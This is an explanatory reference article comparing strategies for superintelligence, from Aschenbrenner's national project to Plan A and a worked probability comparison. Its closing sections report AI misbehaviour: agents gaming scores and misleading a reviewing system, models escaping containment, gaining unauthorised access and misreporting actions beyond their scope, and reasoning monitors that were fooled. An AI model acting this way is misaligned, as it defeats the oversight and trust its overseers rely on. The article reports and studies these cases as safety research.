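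A similar offer would go to a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies. These countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technologies that have both civilian and military uses. In return, the United States and its allies would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

Aschenbrenner's model is how the United States dealt with nuclear weapons. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries develop civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them in return for help with peaceful uses, while the five countries that already had them kept them. Aschenbrenner says American military power ultimately held this system together, and he calls this approach the only one "that's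 been shown to work".

The nuclear precedent fits smaller countries much better than China. The treaty persuaded many countries not to build weapons, but the Soviet Union and China already had theirs when it was signed. The United States had also tried to make a deal from a position of strength in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner could reply that the American advantage in 1946 was far smaller than the one he expects from superintelligence, and that China would have no hope of catching up.

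If the United States could defeat China at will, its offer would be harder to refuse but also harder to trust, because nothing would force it to keep its promise of noninterference. China's leaders might prefer to attack the data centres while they still could. Aschenbrenner gives the risk of desperate, last-minute sabotage as a reason for making the offer. The offer therefore has to come after China believes it has lost but before it decides to strike.

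His plan would also need a way to verify that other countries were keeping their promise not to build superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that inspectors of nuclear programmes can track uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it without limit. Supporters of a halt would track chips instead. The winner of a race could do the same, with superintelligence to help. But if inspectors cannot find secret AI projects, both a halt and the peace that Aschenbrenner wants after the race are at risk.

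### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take over AGI development, whether or not anyone likes it. He compares the shift he expects to March 2020, when American politicians went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within a few weeks, and Congress soon approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. He thinks it will come once AI frightens people, perhaps after a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon or the public learns that Chinese spies are inside the leading laboratories. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027.

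Aschenbrenner's other precedent is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning for President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in 1939, but the government did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941. In the meantime, Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. Aschenbrenner concludes that governments do respond, but late.

The government mobilised in both precedents, so they cannot show how often it fails to. Aschenbrenner's prediction has until 2028 to come true. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and no alliance of democracies had formed. The United States had also relaxed its controls on selling AI chips abroad, which he had expected it to tighten. The nearest equivalent to his project was the Genesis Mission, a presidential order of November 2025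 that likened the effort to the Manhattan Project and directed government laboratories to use AI for science.

Aschenbrenner argues that a national project will happen, but he recognizes that it could still be a bad idea. He heads the last part of his argument "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He also thinks it should happen and calls it the "only sane" option, though he is mainly comparing it with leaving superintelligence to private companies. He has already dismissed a treaty as unrealistic, so a reader who thinks a halt is possible has no reason to accept that the national project is the best choice. He also argues that, if a project is coming anyway, it should start early so that officials have a couple of years to improve security and learn how AI works. This argument is weaker if the project is avoidable.

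He has "no illusions" about governments, expects this one to act late and clumsily, and is not confident that it would handle the safety decisions well. He writes that perhaps nobody is up to the task. He still thinks the government must take charge whichever administration is in office, which means trusting a president whom nobody can choose in advance for the job. He thinks the most important question is whether the project will be competent, and that almost nobody is working on it.

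### The Commission and Gladstone AI

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in 2024. This brought the idea from Aschenbrenner's essays into official advice. A person can support the recommendation without expecting AGI soon. If AGI were fifteen years away, Congress might still want to fund a long programme to build it before China does, though it would have less reason to accept Aschenbrenner's emergency measures.

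Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a government superintelligence project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including researchers at leading AI laboratories, former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. Like Aschenbrenner, they want the United States to beat China, but they are much less sure that it has a lead to protect, because they believe China's spies are already inside every leading American laboratory.

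Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign governments were regularly stealing model weights, and that some executives had dismissed researchers' requests for better security. American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies, while China's face no such restriction, so at any given time China's government might know more than the American government about OpenAI's latest work. Harris and Harris warn that China could wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the laboratory and let Chinese companies complete the work.

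Their most striking findings concern buildings and equipment. In November 2024 they visited a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who looked for ways to disable it. One described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of this attack, but other weaknesses would take years to fix. Many electrical transformers contain Chinese parts that could be used for sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers and can keep working when the server is off.

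Outsiders can check only some of this. Harris and Harris do not name most of their sources and black out many technical details, and nobody carried out the attack on the data centre. The public cases they cite include that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. These cases show that China tries to steal American AI technology and sometimes succeeds, but the claim that it has penetrated every laboratory remains the Harrises' own judgement.

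Harris and Harris of Gladstone want the national project to disrupt rival projects from the start, whereas Aschenbrenner writes mostly about defending American laboratories while they race. They also leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them as contractors or pay them to cooperate. Many of their security measures would be useful even if the government never started a project, which supports the view that security alone does not require a merger.

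Harris and Harris are also more worried about control. They accept that people may be unable to control superintelligence, and say that whether control is possible should be "a huge factor" in national strategy. The project would have to test its control methods and take the results into account when deciding what to build. If Harris and Harris became convinced that control was impossible, their reasoning would push them towards MIRI's position, at least on whether to build superintelligence. But they also say that the project must keep moving fast because China is already racing, and they do not explain which concern should take priority if the tests go badly.

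As evidence of that race, they cite China's announcement of an AI investment worth about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. It came within days of OpenAI announcing Stargate, its huge data centre programme. The investment could be a step towards a Chinese national project, as they suggest, or a response to an American one.

Harris and Harris take short timelines seriously but say there is no guarantee that superintelligence will come soon. In April 2025 they reported that many people in Silicon Valley believed AI would be able to automate most software engineering within a year, and that their interviews suggested this belief was sincere. They argue for urgency mostly because a country that waits for certainty will not have time to build secure data centres and replace Chinese parts.

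### Aschenbrenner as an investor

Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in the outcome. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, began in 2024 on the premise that AI would be the main driver of market returns for the next decade, according to *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026). It borrowed heavily to buy shares, and when AI stocks fell in July 2026 it had to sell most of its public holdings to a rival, Citadel. It still manages more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*.

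*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* warns that his policy advice could raise the value of his investments. He would lose money from a strict halt. The effect of his own plan is harder to predict, since a national project might bring Anthropic large government contracts or force it into a merger on terms its shareholders disliked. His financial interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it does not refute his argument, which he published before his fund had made most of its money.

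In a letter to investors on 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina 2026). In 2024 he had expected it by 2030. He believes that AI is already improving itself and that 2027 will bring three years' worth of progress, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. He also imagines "agent plagues", in which AI agents escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves.

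Press accounts of the letter quote nothing from him on treaties or the national project. He comes closest to discussing a slowdown when he writes as an investor. He expects superintelligence by 2028 "barring a regulatory ban", so he seems to think a ban could delay it, but he does not call for one. He also writes that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade". He forecasts that Anthropic's annual revenue rate will be $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments impose "heavy" restrictions. Even the lower figure is more than five times the company's revenue rate when he wrote, so the restrictions he has in mind would evidently let AI companies keep growing very fast, unlike the halt that MIRI proposes.

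## Mixed positions, and a worked comparison of the dividing beliefs

Some people who expect superintelligence soon want neither a halt nor a national project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would let one country win the race. The AI Futures Project doubts that a halt would last long enough. Amodei believes companies can start slowing down before governments agree on anything.

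### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect superintelligence to give its holder power over everyone else, but they think a race to build it would fail for that reason.

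Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country losing the race to superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the front-runner. If the front-runner keeps control of its superintelligence, the losing country will be at its mercy, and if the front-runner loses control, the losing country may be destroyed along with everyone else. The losing country could use hackers to corrupt a training run, send agents to damage the power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already exists between the United States and China.

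This is also their argument against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The original project was secret, and its enemies couldn't reach it. A modern one would need an enormous data centre that satellites could photograph. They think China would not wait to find out whether the Americans would dominate it or lose control of their own AI, so a national project would provoke an attack that ended it. They would rather keep the standoff stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and by agreeing which AI projects are dangerous enough to attack. Under their plan, the United States would still compete with China in chips and military technology, and would try to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

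The $20,000 attack that Harris and Harris reported supports the claim that sabotage is cheap, but a well-protected project might still survive long enough to win.

The threat is also hard to time. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the AI inside has begun doing its own research. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war over a false alarm. Spies would reduce this danger by letting a government see when it has no need to attack a rival's laboratory. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants would remove that reassurance by keeping spies out.

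Deterrence might give governments extra years, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang largely leave them to decide how to use that time. The standoff does not itself speed up alignment research.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would write a similar threat into a treaty and plan how to use the delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story of what the project's researchers think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

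The deal starts with a halt of about six months, during which nobody trains new models and engineers modify existing data centres so that they can serve customers but not run large training jobs. Training then resumes in new data centres that both countries can audit. Companies there must publish how they train their models, including activity logs, though conversations with customers stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calls this "total research transparency" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. He wants it partly so that outside scientists can find safety problems, and partly so that no company or president can secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them. Model weights stay secret, because anyone who obtained them could continue the work in a hidden facility.

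Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would keep pace with each other by setting a ceiling on how capable any model may be and raising it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. Companies could still run as many copies as they had chips for, so the economy would grow very fast even though the models were no longer improving. In the story, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2037, and governments limit growth to about one doubling a year.

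The project's researchers chose that stopping point because they think people can keep AI at that level under control even if it is misaligned. AI systems from several companies would monitor one another, and testers would keep trying to defeat the monitoring. Researchers would then look for training methods that made the models honest, at least in the situations they could test. Vast numbers of these models would work on alignment methods strong enough for superintelligence. If that work failed, the two countries could extend the pause.

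To deter cheating, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them. China's would go in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. This resembles the standoff that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe, except that the parties agree on the targets in advance and few people would die in an attack.

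#### Why its designers would not simply stop

The AI Futures Project agrees with MIRI that a few months is too little time to solve alignment, but disagrees about how long an agreement could last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely held for two years. He also reports the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The project calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them. If the treaty had not produced an alignment solution by then, it would be at risk of failing.

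Kokotajlo adds that a country that allows some progress can stay ahead of a hidden effort, whereas under a complete halt the hidden effort eventually reaches advanced AI first. In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 quotes the project's own statement of what would change its position: readers should prefer a shutdown if they think a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would add little to safety research, or would add more danger than help. Kokotajlo says evidence that deals can last for decades would strongly support something much closer to a shutdown.

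The scenario's writers each guessed the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, and their answers ranged from about 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments do adopt it. Overall, he expects that nobody will solve the problems in time. These are personal guesses by the people who have thought about the plan the longest and have the most reason to like it.

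The project has some weaker evidence from about a hundred war games, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of the games skipped the hardest step by starting with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of those ten, the players limited computing power without opening up the research and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In the ordinary games, countries often agreed to shut everything down, but usually after an AI had already escaped.

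#### Objections from advocates of a halt

Nate Soares of MIRI called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He still doubts it would work as written, because he expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would be that no one should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that decision makers would be unlikely to listen to it. He sees some value in the attempt, though, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

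The project's researchers accept much of this. They worry most that regulators would approve a dangerous AI because its safety case looks good, especially in the early years. They think a slow pace and public scrutiny would usually prevent this. Soares thinks the mistake is likely even with both, and the two sides have no test that would settle the question before someone tries the plan.

Another supporter of a ban told the AI Futures Project that Plan A leaves researchers too free to share ideas. Someone might publish a learning method so efficient that a modest computer could run a superintelligence, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The project replied that Plan A would slow algorithmic progress considerably, and that forbidding researchers to talk would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. MIRI's draft agreement goes much further and would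 ban publication of some research.

Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets countries keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries that if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the new chips, an intelligence explosion might go many times faster than it would have without a deal. He would instead limit new chips and allow better algorithms, because a country that leaves a deal can start using a new algorithm at once but needs years to build data centres.

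Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because a government can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm, and because some safety methods may need ten times as much computing power. Larsen thinks the construction would be worth the risk only if secret projects are a serious threat, verification works, and each country can rely on the threat of destruction.

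That last condition looks weak. By the 2030s each economy would depend heavily on AI, so a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It might tolerate a breach instead. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hesitate if they thought a breach would probably turn out fine. He still wants an attack to hurt the attacker, so that nobody launches one over a trade dispute.

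#### Objections from sceptics of a deal

Others doubt that the two governments would ever sign. Kokotajlo himself thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now and believe that time is on their side, which would give them little reason to want a deal. He expects them to change their minds if they see more accidents or realize that they can't catch up with American computing power. He thinks the United States may be harder to persuade, because the leader in a race is tempted to believe that everything is fine. The AI companies would also resist publishing their methods, and he suspects publication is the part of the plan least likely to happen.

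Critics also question details of the plan. In a reaction collected by Mowshowitz, Kyle Corbitt wrote that he couldn't see Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres there, especially if they learned that China had chosen Canada as a soft target for the Americans. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains "only half of a deal", because it explains how the two countries would see and threaten each other's data centres but includes almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow.

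Kokotajlo deliberately leaves this open. Each country would regulate its own companies, and if another objected, they would argue, bargain and threaten until one gave way. This avoids a global regulator, but two governments might have to settle a technical dispute about a dangerous new training method while one was threatening to destroy the other's data centres. MIRI's council does have a rule for deadlocks, which is that nothing changes.

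Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. For example, a law could require companies to spend 80 percent of their computing power on serving customers and only 20 percent on research. American restraint would make an offer to China more believable, and it would slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American work. It would also start sooner than the deal in his story, which came a year after his median date for the full automation of AI research, the end of 2028.

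### Pacing the frontier

Amodei has argued for a different way of starting at home. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then share its benefits with countries that cooperated. By September 2026 he was writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In his essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies to slow down together.

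Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

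Amodei's order of steps lets one company begin immediately, whereas a treaty or a national project needs governments to act first. But the step Anthropic could take alone doesn't slow development. Evaluators supply information, and a company can redact what they find, as Anthropic did with METR's most important evidence in November. The second step would slow development, but it needs competitors to agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). American antitrust law may also prevent such an agreement, since competitors usually may not agree to hold back their products.

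If American companies reached an enforceable agreement, Aschenbrenner would have less reason to merge them, because one could pause without another overtaking it. But China would still be free to continue, so the Americans could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed. The AI Futures Project calls this "burn the lead" and rejects it because the lead is only a few months. Amodei's third step would remove that limit, but it would require a deal with China, with all the difficulties of reaching one. His proposal therefore suits someone who thinks alignment needs extra months but not many years, or someone who sees the early steps as a way to make a treaty possible.

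### A worked comparison

The simplified comparison below, made for this reference, uses numbers to show how far these beliefs divide people. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from either camp.

Suppose the American government must choose between starting a national project and seeking a treaty to halt AI development. The project goes well only if the United States wins without a war and uses its power acceptably (probability W) and alignment works in time (probability A). The project's chance of going well is then W × A.

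The estimate for the second option has to include the possibility that a treaty fails. Let T be the chance that governments agree in time and the agreement holds. If both happen, B is the chance of a good outcome after the halt ends. If not, a race follows, and F is the chance that things go well anyway. The chance that seeking a treaty goes well is therefore T × B + (1 − T) × F.

Suppose two people agree that W is 0.6 and B is 0.8, but the pessimist thinks alignment has a 10 percent chance of working in time and the optimist thinks it has an 80 percent chance. Both expect a race after a failed treaty to go somewhat worse than a national project started at once, because the United States would have lost part of its lead during the talks.

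| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment works in time (A) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The project goes well (W × A) | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Things go well after a failed treaty (F) | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Lowest T at which seeking a treaty is better | about 3% | about 29% |

The last row comes from setting the two options equal and solving for T, which gives (W × A − F) ÷ (B − F). This is 0.02 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.026, for the pessimist and 0.13 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.29, for the optimist.

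So two people can agree that a treaty is unlikely and still disagree about whether to seek one. Suppose both put T at 10 percent. By seeking a treaty, the pessimist raises the chance of a good outcome from 6 percent to nearly 12 percent, while the optimist lowers it from 48 percent to just under 40 percent. The argument that China will probably refuse has little effect on the pessimist, who has almost nothing to lose by asking. *AI 2040* gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance, which is above the pessimist's threshold and below the optimist's. But that figure is a forecast of what governments will do, not of what would happen if Washington tried to get a treaty.

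Other beliefs besides alignment can also change the result. Suppose the optimist decides that a national project would probably cause a war or a dictatorship, and cuts W from 0.6 to 0.3. If F falls in proportion, the threshold drops from 29 to about 10 percent. Someone who keeps the optimist's other original numbers but thinks a halt would leave governments with dangerous powers might lower B to 0.6, which raises the threshold to about 52 percent. If B falls below 0.48, no treaty is worth seeking, however likely it is.

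The harm from a failed attempt matters just as much. If failed talks would leave the optimist no worse off, F equals W × A and any chance of a treaty makes it worth trying. The order of steps matters so much in Kokotajlo's revised plan because time spent counting chips, securing laboratories and funding alignment research would be useful whether or not China signed.

Such steps also show that the options can be combined, although the comparison treats them as exclusive. A president could tighten security at American laboratories while negotiating with Beijing, and Aschenbrenner wants a deal after the United States has won. Some combinations work badly. A crash programme might lower T by convincing China that American offers were a trick, or raise T by convincing China that it was losing.

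The chances depend on one another in other ways. A rival close behind would leave the project less time for alignment and make war more likely, so A and W would fall together. A serious accident could make governments more willing to sign a treaty and show that alignment is harder than people had thought. The comparison also counts every bad outcome as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a Chinese victory would seek a treaty at a lower T than these sums give.

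Timelines affect every term. Suppose an earlier date for AGI leads the optimist to cut A from 0.8 to 0.5 and F to about 0.22. The threshold falls from 29 to about 14 percent, which makes a treaty look more attractive. But diplomats would have less time, so the optimist should also lower T. If T falls by more than half, the case for seeking a treaty is weaker than before.

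## Can alignment be solved in the time a lead would buy?

In the worked comparison, the pessimist and the optimist gave opposite advice because they disagreed about the chance that alignment works in time. Aschenbrenner and MIRI's researchers also disagree about that chance, although both say alignment is unsolved and today's methods will not work on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner calls himself strongly optimistic that researchers can solve it, while MIRI's researchers think it may take decades.

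### Aschenbrenner's plan

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT usable. A model tries something, people rate the result, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. This stops working once people can't judge the results. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, raters couldn't tell whether the code contained a hidden security flaw, so training couldn't discourage the model from adding one.

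He worries especially about models that learn by trial and error over long tasks. A model that practises running a business may learn to lie and commit fraud, because doing so sometimes makes money. Developers want to add constraints such as obeying the law, but nobody knows how to do that reliably for a system whose work people can't follow.

His plan is to align systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, then put millions of copies of them to work on aligning their successors. He compares supervising the early systems to a smart high school student checking the work of someone with a doctorate, and supervising superintelligence to a first grader doing the same.

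He thinks researchers can manage the high school version with several partial methods. People can often check work much faster than they can produce it, and an AI assistant could point a reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million. Honesty that a model learns on easy questions might carry over to questions that people can't check. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI tested something similar by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found that the larger model outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. Many models also write out their reasoning in English before they act, so people can read it for signs of bad intentions.

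The plan frightens him too, because an intelligence explosion could take the consequences of a failure from embarrassing to catastrophic in less than a year. New designs would probably stop reasoning in English. Alignment research might also fall behind, because developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its honesty. He would therefore add defences in case alignment fails, such as cutting the data centre off from the internet and perhaps using as much compute to monitor the models as to run them. He concedes that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan".

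A lead would give the project time to stop and check. How much research it could do in that time depends on how much AI speeds up the work. Aschenbrenner expects a speed-up of about tenfold, so the six extra months he has in mind for alignment would yield about five years' worth of research. If alignment needs thirty years of work at the old pace, six months would be enough only with a sixtyfold speed-up. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, which would turn six months into about one year of research. These calculations favor the plan because they assume that AI helps alignment research as much as it helps other AI research.

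### MIRI's reasons for doubt

Scher and colleagues leave the full argument for expecting extinction to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they give their reasons for thinking alignment is hard.

An automated process produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, so engineers can't correct a fault by finding and editing a line of code. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern in the weights to a particular kind of input or output. But nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training, and nobody can give it a chosen goal by adjusting the weights by hand. Models are nevertheless getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them building a rival,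 or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Advocates of a halt expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Aircraft engineers learn from crashes and improve the next design, but people who lost control of a superintelligence would not get to build another one. Tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute, because how a model behaves when it cannot seize power is little evidence of what it would do if it could. Aschenbrenner similarly worries that models may learn to behave well only while people are watching.

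### Trusting the first automated researchers

The two sides agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether there will be a stage when AI systems are capable enough to do alignment research and people can still catch and correct the systems' mistakes. Aschenbrenner thinks this stage will come and that a well-run project could make good use of it. MIRI's researchers fear that systems weak enough to trust will be too weak to solve alignment.

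An untrustworthy AI doing alignment research could quietly cause great harm without any model escaping from a data centre. Suppose it reports that a new training method makes models honest, when the method only makes them better at passing honesty tests. Developers who believe the report will use the method on the next generation of models, which will then help to train the generation after that.

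False reports are easier to catch in some kinds of research than in others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that developers should be most optimistic about automating alignment work that they can check by experiment or formal proof, and that a great deal of this automated work could help them automate the rest. This answers part of MIRI's objection. But it helps only if experiments on systems that are safe to experiment on can solve enough of the problem.

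### The August 2026 study

At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In April 2026, researchers reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed people on a closely related problem. A broader test followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks by exploiting how they are scored. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on a single chip, and tested it on several public tests. It could then try again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one more test for each failure hidden from the agents, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the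 model's general abilities.

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top method for each failure also beat the original model's score on the hidden test, and the methods that the researchers tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, kept their gains. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

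The humans were 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate experiment, which is harder to dismiss, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

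The check on general abilities was also loose, since it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer would want to know whether such losses were real before using these methods on a product.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

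One experiment came closer to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which weaker systems align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), so the experiment shows little about what happens when the gap is large.

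This is good evidence that AI systems can already fix known failures that people know how to measure. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people, so developers could do far more of this work than they do now. That supports the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, but it doesn't address MIRI's main worry, failures that nobody has identified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study research whose results are hard to check, and that agents have no target when a failure has no test. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

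Anthropic's researchers have found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This could be another problem for a plan that relies on millions of agents working together.

### Failures in frontier models

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has deactivated.

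Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them online.

Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After a closer look, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. In the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said.

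The Mythos 5 incident is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that people can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read the reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. A different monitor, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. But the models kept to the tasks they had been given, did not try to hide the evidence and did not cooperate with other agents. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. People found these serious failures and could work on reducing them, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

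The incidents made Anthropic less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, kept the "low" rating.

Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it added tests based on real incidents, and that the model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to reverse. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its product safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is a misuse risk and doesn't suggest that the model has hidden goals.

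MIRI's researchers could accept all of these results and still doubt what they show about a more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its models but warns that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier assessment on similar grounds and adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family as the one being assessed, so they may have shared its blind spots.

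Alignment can get worse from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI cancelled its October release.

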